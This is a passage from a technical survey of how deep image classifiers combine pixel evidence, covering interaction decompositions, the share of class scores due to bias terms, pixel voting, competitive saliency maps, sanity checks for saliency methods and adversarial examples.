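In the example, the single-part effects add up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The order-0 interactions add up to 3 and have a weight of 2/3, so they contribute 2. The order-1 interactions add up to 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 and have a weight of 1/3, so they contribute 3. The total is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, the score for the complete picture.

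In an additive classifier, every interaction would be zero and the single-part effects would fully determine the output. But the decomposition, like the exact pixel sum, holds for any network, so whether combinations matter depends on how large the interaction terms are.

### Strong interactions at both ends

Deng and colleagues divided each image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches (n = 256) and filled hidden patches with the average pixel value. They tested AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets on ImageNet, Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-10. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so for each network they sampled 50 correctly classified images, 200 pairs of patches per image, and 100 sets of visible patches for each pair and order.

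Interactions were strong when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the other patches were visible, and weakest when about half were. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same team, reports the same U-shaped curve in GoogLeNet and five vision transformers (ViT, DeiT, PVT, TNT and Swin). The curve also appeared in networks for language, three-dimensional shapes and tables of data. It had formed by the tenth pass through the training images and changed little afterwards.

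The proposed explanation is that middle orders are harder to learn. An order-m interaction averages over all the ways of choosing m visible parts from the other n − 2. With 12 parts there is one way to choose none of the other ten, one way to choose all ten, and 252 ways to choose five. If different choices push the network's weights in unrelated directions during training, the pushes mostly cancel in the middle orders. Under this assumption, the learning signal is proportional to

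(n − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1)) × 1 / √(number of possible choices)

The formula gives a U shape, but it matches real networks only after a large adjustment. With 256 patches, it makes the middle-order signal more than 10^37 times weaker than the order-0 signal. Deng and colleagues fitted the curves with a much smaller n, arguing that a network's internal features are highly redundant. That may be reasonable, but it makes the close fit only modest support for the theory.

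The curve depends on how a network was trained. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) reports that middle-order interactions become stronger if a network first learns to fill in hidden patches. Unlike such a network, an ordinary classifier has not seen many images with large parts missing, so its weak middle-order interactions may partly reflect how it reacts to half-hidden images.

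### What the curve does not measure

The published curves don't show how far a network is from being additive, because they plot the interaction strength at each order divided by the average strength over all orders. If every interaction in a network were a thousand times smaller, the curve would be the same, even though the network would be much closer to additive. One would need the actual sizes of the interactions to compare them with single-part effects.

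Strong interactions also don't necessarily contribute much to the score. An interaction's weight in the decomposition falls steadily as more of the image becomes visible. With 256 patches, a middle-order interaction has about ten times the weight of one measured with 95% of the patches visible. Weak middle-order interactions could therefore contribute more in total than strong high-order ones.

Two patches can affect each other's contribution even when their measured middle-order interaction is weak. Suppose their interaction is +2 with half of the possible sets of visible patches and −2 with the other half. The average is zero, although the patches interact every time. The method takes absolute values only after averaging over the sets, so it can't distinguish this case from a pair that never interacts.

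The choice of score creates a different problem. Deng and colleagues didn't use the class score itself but the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability of the right class. With more than two classes, the log-odds can show interactions even if every class score is additive. Suppose the right class always scores 0. One patch adds 4 to the score of one rival class, and another patch adds 4 to the score of a second rival. There is no interaction in any class score, but the interaction in the log-odds is

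−log(e⁴ + e⁴) + 2 × log(e⁴ + 1) − log(2) ≈ 2.65

This happens because the second rival makes less difference when the first is already strong. Some of the measured interactions may therefore come from turning scores into probabilities. Repeating the measurement with class scores instead of probabilities would show how many do.

### Pixels, patches and where to cut

The remaining interactions are a serious problem for the view that classifiers add up evidence pixel by pixel, but less so for the view that they add it up patch by patch. The 2021 study paired patches that lay within two patches of each other, because nearby patches tend to interact more strongly. Each patch was 14 pixels wide on a 224-pixel photograph, so two adjacent patches span 28 pixels and can fit inside a single 33-pixel BagNet patch. BagNet could therefore show strong interactions between them even though it adds up the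 evidence from its own larger patches exactly.

Interactions also occur between single pixels. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) averaged each pixel's interactions with its close neighbours and found that the averages were lower near edges than inside objects, clearly enough that a map of them looked like the original image. The paper's explanation is that a changed pixel near an edge blends in, while one in the middle of an object can change what the area seems to show. The effect of a pixel therefore depends on its neighbours, as one would expect if the network processes small areas as a whole.

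Larger parts leave fewer interactions to measure, because some combinations end up inside a single part. In the bird example, interactions account for 5 of the 9 points when the eye and the beak are separate. If we treat them as one part, the face, its single effect is 5 and the wing's is 2. The interaction between the face and the wing is then 9 − 5 − 2 + 0 = 2, so interactions account for only 2 of the 9 points, even though the classifier and the picture are the same.

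The measured interaction also depends on the fill colour. If another fill colour gave the eye alone a score of 3 and the beak alone a score of 2, without changing the score for both, their order-0 interaction would fall from 3 to 0. Low orders are especially sensitive to the choice of fill because it covers nearly the whole image. High orders better reflect how the network processes a normal photograph because most of the image stays visible.

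Researchers divide and mask images in different ways. In its tests of AlexNet and VGG networks, *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) used only ten parts, taken from the central area of an 8-by-8 grid. It masked them by setting values to zero in an intermediate layer instead of changing the image. A middle-order interaction then involves about four other large parts, compared with about 127 small ones in the 16-by-16 grid, so the two results can't be compared directly, even for the same network.

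### Interactions and adversarial changes

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to classifiers being nearly linear, which seems to fit poorly with strong interactions between image parts. But the 2021 study by Deng and colleagues found that adversarial changes to ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet photographs mainly affected high-order interactions and hardly affected low-order ones.

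The two findings can both be right, because a network can respond almost additively to small changes around one photograph and still rely on combinations when large parts appear or disappear. An attack uses the slopes at the complete photograph. When most of the photograph is hidden, the slopes are different and the same change may have little effect. The attack then shows up in the decomposition as a change in high-order interactions, because it works only when most of the other patches are visible.

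### Do ordinary networks depend on structure?

Deng and colleagues also tested more directly whether networks use the overall structure of an image. They hid random patches in one set of images and patches around the border in another, leaving a connected area in the centre. A network that depends on structure should do better with the connected area.

The team also trained some networks with a penalty for using low-order interactions. These networks lost much more accuracy with scattered masks than with border masks, and the gap was much smaller for ordinary networks. The team found the same difference when it left a connected area visible in a random place. This suggests that the difference doesn't arise only because objects are often in the centre of a photograph, where border masks may hide less of them. The team concluded in 2021 that ordinary networks mostly use local patterns, much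 like a bag of words. The 2025 study is a little more cautious and describes their use of global structure as partial.

This conclusion is closer to the patch view than one might expect from a study of interactions. It also fits the anagram results for ResNet-50 and the separate-versus-joint masking test, in which VGG-16 showed few interactions between distant parts. The strongest evidence that networks combine distant parts comes mostly from transformers trained with captions or without labels.

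Networks can reach similar accuracy with different mixtures of interactions. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary VGG-16 reached 90.50% accuracy, a version trained to avoid high orders reached 89.99%, and one trained to avoid low orders reached 90.84%. The differences were larger for AlexNet on Tiny-ImageNet, where the version that avoided high orders did best, reaching 58.68% compared with 56.00% for ordinary training.

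## Whether the large bias share shows that classifiers rely on biases

The four views first disagree about the bias terms. In the frozen ImageNet classifiers that Navarrete Michelini and colleagues examined, the constant r made up 78 to 95% of the top class's score on average. If classifiers get most of their evidence from biases, a sum over pixels leaves most of it out, so the view that each pixel votes fails. The patch view avoids this problem because it counts biases as part of each patch's score.

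However, the share only describes the frozen system. It doesn't show whether a network needs its biases to classify images. Finding that out requires removing the biases and testing the network again.

### Dropping r and doing without biases

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019) argued in *Bias Also Matters* that biases make a real contribution to correct predictions. To answer both questions on the same data, they trained some networks with biases and others without. For the networks with biases, they split the scores for each test image into the pixel part (F times the image) and r, then classified the images by each part alone. The table gives the reported accuracies in per cent. CIFAR-100 has small colour photographs in 100 classes, and Fashion-MNIST has small grey pictures of clothing in ten.

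| Data | Full network | Pixel part alone | r alone | Trained without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 71.5 | 62.2 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.8 | 40.3 | 36.5 | 62.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.7 | 76.1 | 24.6 | 94.1 |

On CIFAR-10, ignoring r lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points, but training without biases lowers it by only 4. On Fashion-MNIST, the drops are 19 points and less than 1 point. Networks trained with biases therefore depend heavily on r, even though networks can learn to classify almost as well without biases.

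The column for r alone shows an accuracy of 62.2% on CIFAR-10. If r were a fixed constant, it would favour the same class for every image and be right about 10% of the time. It does better because it depends on the image. A bias share of 85% therefore doesn't mean that the image accounts for only 15% of the score.

### Setting the biases of trained networks to zero

Grabska-Barwińska set the biases to zero in more than 20 published ImageNet classifiers and measured their accuracy again without retraining. Accuracy collapsed in most of them. The exceptions were AlexNet, its close relative CaffeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and two versions of Inception V1. Only one of these six lost more than 1% accuracy. It is CaffeNet in the main text but the Caffe version of Inception V1 in the supplement.

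These six were also the only networks in the survey without batch normalization. In the others, the constants from batch normalization recentre the values inside each layer. Setting them to zero gives the later layers values very different from those they were trained on. The collapse shows that the trained weights depend on the constants, but a different set of weights might work without them.

To test whether classifiers rely on biases, Grabska-Barwińska gradually shrank the biases of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 to zero while training the other weights to reproduce the original network's outputs. For ResNet-50, the terms shrunk to zero included the means and learned shifts of batch normalization, but not its scales and variances. VGG-16 recovered its full original accuracy, and ResNet-50 recovered more than 99% of its own.

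The bias share averaged 85.5% in VGG-19, which hardly changed when its biases were set to zero, and 82.0% in ResNet-50, which needed retraining. The bias share would not have predicted this difference.

Some large bias terms may not help the network classify images. In the original ResNet-50, a photograph of a gazelle got a "gazelle" score of 18.3, but the units' contributions added up to a negative number in many layers. In the bias-free version, they added up to the score, 20.2, in every layer. Grabska-Barwińska suggests that biases let a network carry a value with its sign reversed. Suppose one layer computes 10 − x and the next subtracts the result from 10. If x is 2, the hidden unit has the value 8 and contributes −8, and the later bias contributes 10, so the output is 2 again. The later bias is five times the output, even though the two layers together leave x unchanged.

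### How VGG-16 can have a large bias share and hardly need its biases

In VGG-16, r averaged 84.2% of the top score, yet removing the biases made almost no difference to accuracy. The two results are compatible because removing biases also changes which units are on. A network with one pixel, x, and three hidden units shows how:

- h1 = ReLU(x + 4)
- h2 = ReLU(3x − 4)
- h3 = ReLU(2x)
- score A = h1 + h2
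- score B = h3

At x = 1, the second unit is off because its input is −1. Score A is 5. The pixel contributes 1 and the bias contributes 4, so the bias share is 80%.

| Version of the network | Score A | Score B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 2 | A |
| Frozen, with r left out | 1 | 2 | B |
| All biases set to zero | 4 | 2 | A |

Leaving out r gives the wrong answer because the second unit stays off. Setting the biases to zero turns that unit on, and it contributes 3, nearly as much as the lost bias. In the original network, a negative bias kept the unit off, so it passed on no evidence from the pixel, and a positive bias elsewhere made up for this.

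If no unit in VGG-16 switched when the biases were removed, exactly the frozen pixel part would remain, or about 16% of the top score on average. The network could still give the same answer if every class's score shrank by the same factor. Grabska-Barwińska found that the scores after removal were close to the original scores times a single factor below 1, so the networks mostly became less confident. The closer that factor is to 1, the more of the lost score the switching units must have restored.

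The maps of contributions also changed very little. In VGG-16, the maps from before and after the removal had a correlation above 0.95 in every layer. Their totals could still differ, because adding the same amount to every value in a map doesn't change its correlation with other maps. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so raising each pixel's contribution by 0.0003 would add about 15 to the class score. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, as they did in the "pixel discussions", their total can be a small part of the score even though the individual contributions are large.

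A test that leaves the weights and biases unchanged supports the same conclusion. In a ReLU network, multiplying the image and every bias by the same positive number multiplies all the scores by that number. Multiplying only the pixel values by 100 therefore gives the same prediction as dividing every bias by 100. Grabska-Barwińska found that VGG-16 and VGG-19 tolerated pixel values up to 100 times their normal size, as one would expect if their predictions hardly need the biases.

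Conversely, reducing the pixel values to a tenth has the same effect as making every bias ten times as large. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, tested the effect of reducing pixel values on networks trained with and without biases. A ResNet-50 with biases classified 75.37% of ImageNet images correctly at normal contrast, 47.27% with pixel values at a tenth, and 3.39% at a fortieth. A ResNet-50 without biases stayed at 73.82% throughout. Biases of the wrong size can therefore ruin a classifier's predictions, even though a network trained without biases does nearly as well as one with them at normal contrast.

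### Networks trained without biases

Setting biases to zero after training tests networks that learned to work with them. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) instead compares ImageNet classifiers trained with and without biases. Without them, top-5 accuracy fell from 79.21% to 78.54% for AlexNet, from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG-16, and from 92.56% to 91.12% for a variant of ResNet-50.

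Geng and colleagues found a similar loss of 1.55 points in top-1 accuracy for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, an 18-layer ResNet scored 67.62% with biases and 67.33% without, a much smaller loss than the 4 points in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The loss evidently depends on the network, its training and the task.

Some networks lose considerably more. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* compares its own models with standard ImageNet networks, both in their published form and trained without biases. The differences it reports imply these top-1 accuracies for the standard networks:

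| Network | With biases (%) | Without biases (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 70.4 | 69.6 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 73.5 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 70.1 | 7.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 71.4 | 5.7 |
| DenseNet-169 | 75.6 | 74.7 | 0.9 |

A loss of 7.3 points is not negligible, but the losses have no clear relation to the bias share. ResNet-101 has the largest loss and the smallest bias share of the five networks, at 80.2%. The two DenseNets have almost the same share, about 95%, but one lost over six times as much accuracy as the other. The larger losses may partly reflect training difficulties, since the bias-free ResNet-101 did worse than the bias-free ResNet-50, a smaller network of the same design.

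Geng and colleagues suggest that image classifiers can usually manage without biases because a photograph keeps its label when its contrast changes, and a bias-free network automatically gives the same answer at every contrast. This restriction would be a serious problem if a faint picture and a strong picture of the same thing belonged to different classes. A bias-free network also gives every class a score of zero when all the pixel values are zero, whereas the standard networks in the study favoured some classes even then.

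Removing the biases from a ReLU network also makes integrated gradients, with an all-zero baseline, give the same contributions as gradient times input. Without biases, moving along the straight line from the baseline to the image multiplies every unit's input by the same positive number, so no unit switches on or off and the slopes stay the same. Hesse and colleagues measured an average relative difference between the two methods of 79 to 98% in networks with biases and at most 1.2% in networks without them. The remaining difference comes from approximating the average slope along the line with a limited number of steps.

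Without biases, the pixel sum is complete, and VGG-16 loses almost no accuracy. But completeness doesn't make the sum a better guide to the important parts of the image. Grabska-Barwińska found that the bias-free ResNet-50 gave better signed maps in most layers, but not in the top two, which gave the best maps.

### Substitutes for the missing biases

A network without bias parameters can still compute a value that acts like a bias. Hesse and colleagues suspect that their networks learned to average values within a layer to compensate for the missing biases, but they did not test this. An average over many values varies less from image to image than any single value, so it could partly replace a constant bias.

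*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* provides more direct evidence. Its networks have no biases, and by design their pixel contributions add up to the full output. In some of them, including an 18-layer ResNet, the edges of the image contributed strongly to every class, and the object's features then counted against the wrong classes. Every photograph has edges in the same places, so a network can use them as a nearly constant signal. Subtracting the average contribution map over all classes removed the edge contributions and made the object stand out.

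The team attributes this to the training objective, which rewarded very low scores for all the wrong classes. Training with a less extreme target for those classes produced maps that concentrated on the object. The finding concerns networks with an unusual design and objective, so it isn't clear how often ordinary bias-free networks use edges this way.

Still, it shows that even when the bias share is zero, some pixel contributions may not be evidence about the object. The contributions from the edges are part of an exact sum over pixels, but they act as a bias.

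Some ways of encoding an image make the substitution exact. If a network receives both x and 1 − x for each pixel, as the B-cos networks do for each colour value, a bias of 3 equals 3·x + 3·(1 − x). Replacing the bias with these two terms would not change an ordinary network's output for any image, but its bias share would fall to zero.

### The share depends on which brightness counts as zero

The bias share can change even without extra inputs. Suppose a classifier has one pixel, x, and its score is 2x + 3. At x = 1 the score is 5, and the bias accounts for 3 of it, or 60%. If we add 1.5 to every pixel value, so that x′ = x + 1.5, the same score is 2x′, which has no bias. If we subtract 1 instead, so that x″ = x − 1, the same score is 2x″ + 5.

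| Coding | Score formula | Pixel value | Pixel part | Bias | Bias share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2x + 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| x′ = x + 1.5 | 2x′ | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| x″ = x − 1 | 2x″ + 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 100% |

The picture, the slope and the score are the same in all three rows. Only the brightness that counts as zero has changed.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, did this with a real network. They trained a classifier with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on MNIST digits coded from 0 to 1. They made a second network for the same digits coded from −1 to 0 by changing each first-layer unit's bias from b to b − w·m, where w is the unit's weights and m is the shift in the input. This cancels the shift exactly, so both networks had the same weights, slopes and predictions, with an accuracy of 98.3%, but their gradient times input maps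 differed. Integrated gradients also gave different maps with an all-zero baseline, but the same maps with a baseline of blank pixels.

The shift doesn't have to be uniform. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every digit and adjusted the biases to cancel it, the checkerboard appeared in the gradient times input maps. It also appeared in the integrated gradients maps, even with the blank baseline that had worked before.

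For any frozen network, a shift of m leaves F unchanged and replaces r with r − F·m. A suitable m can therefore give a single image any bias share, and one shift can even do this for many images at once. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues averaged the share over 100 photographs. Making the top class's r zero for all of them means solving 100 linear equations by adjusting the 150,528 values in m, one for each colour value in a photograph. A solution exists unless the slopes for some photographs are weighted sums of those for others. The resulting shift would probably look like noise, and nobody would choose it as a natural coding, but the network would classify every image as before.

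A uniform change in brightness is much more limited, so it might not bring the average share close to zero. But even among ordinary ways of coding images, zero can stand for different shades. The pretrained classifiers in that study normally receive images with the average colour of the training photographs subtracted, so zero usually stands for a middling shade rather than black. The value of r would be different if pixel values were measured from black.

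The result of setting biases to zero also depends on the coding. In the example above, removing the bias changes the score at x = 1 from 5 to 2 in the first coding, leaves it at 5 in the second and reduces it to 0 in the third. Removal tests on trained networks therefore apply to the coding those networks use. The choice of coding probably matters little for the VGG networks, which were among the most tolerant when Grabska-Barwińska added constants to all the pixel values without adjusting the biases. Adding these constants has nearly the same effect as changing the biases of the first layer.

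### What matters for the choice of class

The bias share also depends on where zero is set on the scale of class scores. In the network with three hidden units, adding 100 to each class's bias would raise A's score to 105 and B's to 102. The bias share of A would rise from 80% to 99%, but the chosen class and the probabilities would stay the same. A classifier chooses between classes by the differences between their scores, so a bias that raises every score equally can make up most of a score without influencing the decision.

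A more useful measure is how much the biases contribute to the gap between the top two classes. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, they made up most of this gap in some models, depending on the type of normalization. In 20-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, they did so with batch normalization and when each channel of an image was normalized separately. They had little influence when the network normalized all of an image's values in a layer together, and they even seemed to favour the runner-up when it normalized each position separately. So biases help decide the class in some networks, but the bias share of a single score can't identify which ones. The gap measure also depends on which brightness counts as zero, because a shift can change r by different amounts for different classes.

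The residual share measures how much of a score the pixel contributions miss, for a given image and coding. It doesn't measure how much accuracy the network would lose without biases, or how much of the score is independent of the image. The large shares are therefore a weak objection to the idea that classifiers add up evidence from the image, but a strong objection to explaining an existing network by its frozen pixel part alone. On CIFAR-10, the class with the highest pixel total was correct for only 71.5% of images, while the network itself classified 90.9% correctly. In a bias-free version of VGG-16, the pixel contributions add up to the whole score, so this objection doesn't apply, but the slopes still change from one image to another.

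## Whether the class with the most pixel votes is the class chosen

If pixel contributions add up to the whole score, the network always picks the class with the highest total. That class need not get the most votes, because a vote ignores the size of a contribution. For example, suppose an image has five pixels and there are two classes, A and B. If three pixels each add 1 to A's score and the other two each add 5 to B's, A gets more votes, but the network picks B because its total is 10 and A's is 3.

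| Class | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Total | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

A wins the vote by three to two, but B wins the sum by six to three, so the network picks B. Across the five pixels, A's contribution minus B's is 1, 1, 1, −3 and −3. A wins the vote because the median of these differences is positive (1), but B has the larger sum because their mean is negative (−0.6).

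With three or more classes, a class can even have the highest total without winning a single pixel, as in the three-cell example in the section on patches. So the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the class with the most pixel votes is chosen. Whether trained networks choose that class on real photographs has to be checked by counting.

### The missing count

The basic test is to count the votes for all 1,000 classes on a large set of images and report how often the class with the most votes is the one the network predicts. The set should include images the network gets wrong, because votes that only pick out the object would tend to favour the correct class even when the network predicts a different one. The maps should not be rescaled to sum to each class score, because that lets the score influence the votes.

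Nobody seems to have published a count of pixel votes for each class. In the closest experiment, Brendel and Bethge counted patches, rather than pixels, that scored above a threshold, and they used a network built to add up patch scores. The pixel test wouldn't be especially hard to run. Each photograph needs one backward pass per class, so 1,000 photographs and 1,000 classes would take a million passes.

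High agreement would make the vote a good summary of the network's behaviour, but it wouldn't show that the network counts votes, because the class scores determine the network's choice whenever the two disagree.

### Classes competing for pixels

Gupta and Arora (2019) independently made a similar comparison between classes in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. A saliency method scores each pixel by its importance to the network's answer. They trained a version of AlexNet on MNIST and drew gradient-times-input maps of a handwritten 3 for several classes. The 3 was clearly visible in every map. The maps for 5 and 7 also had positive values where those digits would have strokes.

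They concluded that much of a single map is incidental to the choice of class, and proposed a method called competitive gradient times input. The method keeps a pixel's contribution in a class's map only if it is positive and the highest among all the classes, or negative and the lowest. It sets the rest of the map to zero. In a colour image, it compares the classes separately for each colour value.

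The table applies this rule to four pixels and three classes, with made-up contributions.

| Pixel | A | B | C | Pixel vote | Kept for A | Kept for B | Kept for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | B | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 | B | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | 2 | C | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 2 | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |

B gets the most votes, although A has the highest total. Competitive gradient times input differs from voting because it keeps the sizes of the contributions and can count the same pixel as support for one class and opposition to another. Here the totals of the kept contributions still rank the classes correctly, but the rule doesn't guarantee this. A class whose contribution is a close second at every pixel could have the highest score and an empty map.

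Pixel 2 illustrates the reasoning behind the rule. It contributes 3 to A, the chosen class, but 4 to B, whose total is lower. Gupta and Arora argue that such a pixel is evidence for B rather than A, so it may not be very relevant to the choice of A.

This comparison makes sense only if contributions to different classes are on the same scale. Gupta and Arora justify it by completeness, which gradient times input satisfies exactly only in networks without biases. For networks with biases, they rely on an observation from VGG-19 that, for one randomly selected ImageNet photograph, the sum of the pixel contributions to each class rose roughly linearly with the class score. They acknowledge that there is no theory for this and assume that completeness holds approximately, up to a scale factor.

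The straight line is compatible with the large bias share in VGG-19, which averaged 85.5% of the top score. If pixels supplied about 15% of every class's score and biases supplied the rest, pixel totals and full scores would rank the classes in the same order. But the line across the 1,000 classes is only rough. If the top two classes' scores differ by 2, their pixel totals should differ by only about 0.3, so a small departure from the line could reverse their order. Wang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the class with the highest pixel total was right much less often than the full network, which suggests that such departures matter, at least in some networks.

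Gupta and Arora use "vote" for a contribution of any size, and they never use the number of pixels won to predict a class. Even a perfect line would therefore be evidence that the classifier adds up contributions, not that it chooses the class that wins the most pixels.

### Convincing maps from random networks

Their main aim was to pass a set of tests from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The idea is that if a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues destroyed it in three ways:

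- They replaced the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output and working down.
- They randomized a single layer and left the others as they were.
- They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized the wrong labels.

Plain slopes changed substantially in these tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that drops negative values at each ReLU on the way back to the image, hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights. With gradient times input, the map for a photograph of a junco still showed the bird after they had randomized several blocks of layers in Inception v3. When they ranked the pixels by the absolute size of their contributions, the ranking stayed similar to the original, but when they kept the signs, the correlation between the rankings fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized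 the top layers.

Multiplying by the image explains most of this. The next table uses two sets of random slopes for the same five pixels.

| Pixel value | First random slope | Contribution | Second random slope | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | −0.3 | −0.03 |

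Both maps are blank where the image is blank and strong where it is bright, so both show the object. The slopes have nothing in common, but this is visible only in the signs.

Slopes alone can also trace an object even when the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a sum over all positions. The slope at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are on. In a uniform area, all the units are in the same state, so the slopes are equal. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so do the slopes. Even a random filter can therefore produce a map that looks like the output of an edge detector.

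Voting partly solves this problem. In a greyscale image, multiplying all the classes' slopes by the same positive pixel value doesn't change which is largest, so a bright pixel and a dim one with the same slopes vote for the same class. But if zero represents a medium shade, as it usually does for ImageNet classifiers, darker pixels have negative values and vote for the class with the lowest slope. Boundaries between light and dark areas could then appear in the votes even if the network is untrained.

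The published pictures of votes also show the photograph's pixels wherever the vote went to a given class, so they would contain recognizable pieces of the scene whatever the votes meant. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues mention Adebayo and colleagues' warning about judging maps by their appearance but report no randomization test of the votes.

### Passing by going blank

Gupta and Arora ran these tests on their competitive maps. When they randomized any single layer of VGG-19, even just the final one, the map of a bird went almost blank, while ordinary gradient times input still showed the bird. With VGG-16 and layer-wise relevance propagation, competition removed much, but not all, of the bird's outline. In an AlexNet that had memorized shuffled MNIST labels with over 98% accuracy, competition removed the shape of a 3 that gradient times input still showed. These results are example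 images judged by eye, with no measure of similarity.

The maps go blank because each class keeps few pixels when there are many classes. If the slopes for k classes are random and unrelated, each class has a 1 in k chance of having the highest contribution at a pixel. Gupta and Arora conclude that each pixel is removed from a class's map with probability 1 − 1/k. Their rule also keeps the lowest negative contribution, so the chance of keeping a pixel is closer to 2/k. That leaves about 0.2% of the values in each map with the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and would leave about 20% with ten digits.

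A blank map for a randomized network is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful, because the network still computes class scores from the pixels and picks the highest. Some pixels still affect this useless choice, and a faithful explanation would show which ones. The same is true of the network that memorized the wrong labels. A nearly empty map shows that few pixels favour the chosen class over every rival, which can happen even when the pixels together clearly favour that class.

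Gupta and Arora also try to explain why competition doesn't erase the map of a properly trained network. The slopes for the chosen class are correlated with the image, since multiplying each slope by its pixel's value and adding up the products gives a high total. They simulated this with random vectors representing an image and two classes that shared half their important features. After competition, the chosen class kept a sizeable part of its total, from both the shared features and the others.

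Their simulation has only one rival class, however, while an ImageNet class has 999. They add that if each class concentrates its score on 20% of the pixels, two classes would compete for only about 4%. But if 999 rivals each concentrated on an unrelated fifth of the image, nearly every pixel would have a competitor. The maps of trained networks do survive, so real classes must overlap in a more orderly way, but the simulation doesn't explain how.

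Later work also casts doubt on how much the randomization tests can prove. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues showed that maps of pure noise get excellent scores on a common version of the test. That version gives better scores when the maps before and after randomization are less similar, and two unrelated noise maps are about as dissimilar as possible, so a method can improve its score by becoming noisier.

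Binder and colleagues also compared the tests with a measure of faithfulness. They replaced the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did clearly better than gradient times input and integrated gradients, although they did worse under randomization. The team acknowledges that blurred patches make unusual images, so this measure is also imperfect.

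Part of the disagreement arises because randomizing the top of a network leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake surface, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it. In a 34-layer ResNet, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original scores after the team randomized some layers, because the connections that skip those layers still passed on the original signal. A faithful map should then stay partly the same. Binder and colleagues recommend using the tests only to check whether a map responds to randomization at all, not to rank methods whose maps do.

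Whether a method passes also depends on how researchers display the maps and on the task. Binder and colleagues point to a 2018 note in which Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly found that integrated gradients passes if its maps keep their signs. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed when the task used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label.

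Gupta and Arora themselves called for subtler tests that disrupt the network less. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022), Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues proposed that a method should be able to justify the network's label and no other, because they had found that a well-chosen mask can make a network support a wrong label. One CIFAR-10 classifier gave a picture of a bird a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". When shown only the pixels ranked highest by a mask made for "frog", it gave "frog" a probability of about 0.71, averaged over different numbers of visible pixels.

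The shape of the greyed-out area can also give the network information about the class. So even if a network recognized a cougar from only the pixels that vote for "cougar", this would be weak evidence without the same test on the pixels that vote for other classes.

### Votes after a successful attack

An image altered to change the network's answer is a good test of the voting claim, because the votes should change with the answer. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues altered photographs with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel value slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. They show the votes for four of these photographs. The attack failed on a photograph of a strawberry, whose pixels still voted mostly for the top class. In the other three, the attack succeeded and the pixels stopped voting for the original class, but in most cases few of them voted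 for the new one.

The team suggests that the attack scatters the votes over all 1,000 classes. As support, they report that the contributions of individual layers in the VGG networks also became erratic, with much larger positive and negative values that varied from image to image.

The class with the most votes could still be the one chosen even if the votes are scattered. If the votes from a photograph's 50,176 pixels were spread evenly, each class would get about 50. The new class could win with 100 votes, which would be almost invisible in a picture. The published images show the votes for only two classes, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

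Another explanation is that the pixel votes do not determine the network's choice. The attack adds up tiny effects from a very large number of colour values. Together, these effects could change the network's choice even if the new class gained very few pixels, because a pixel changes its vote only if two classes were already almost tied there.

This explains why the new class could win with few votes, but not why the old class lost nearly all of its own. The slopes probably have to change as well for that to happen, which is plausible because even small alterations switch many units. The old class's loss of votes is also limited evidence, because it fell to between 33rd and 170th place in the three successful attacks, and almost any method that compares classes would show it losing support.

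The few votes for the new class are evidence against the voting claim, but three photographs without vote totals aren't enough to refute it. Counting the votes for every class in the same images would show whether the new class had the most.
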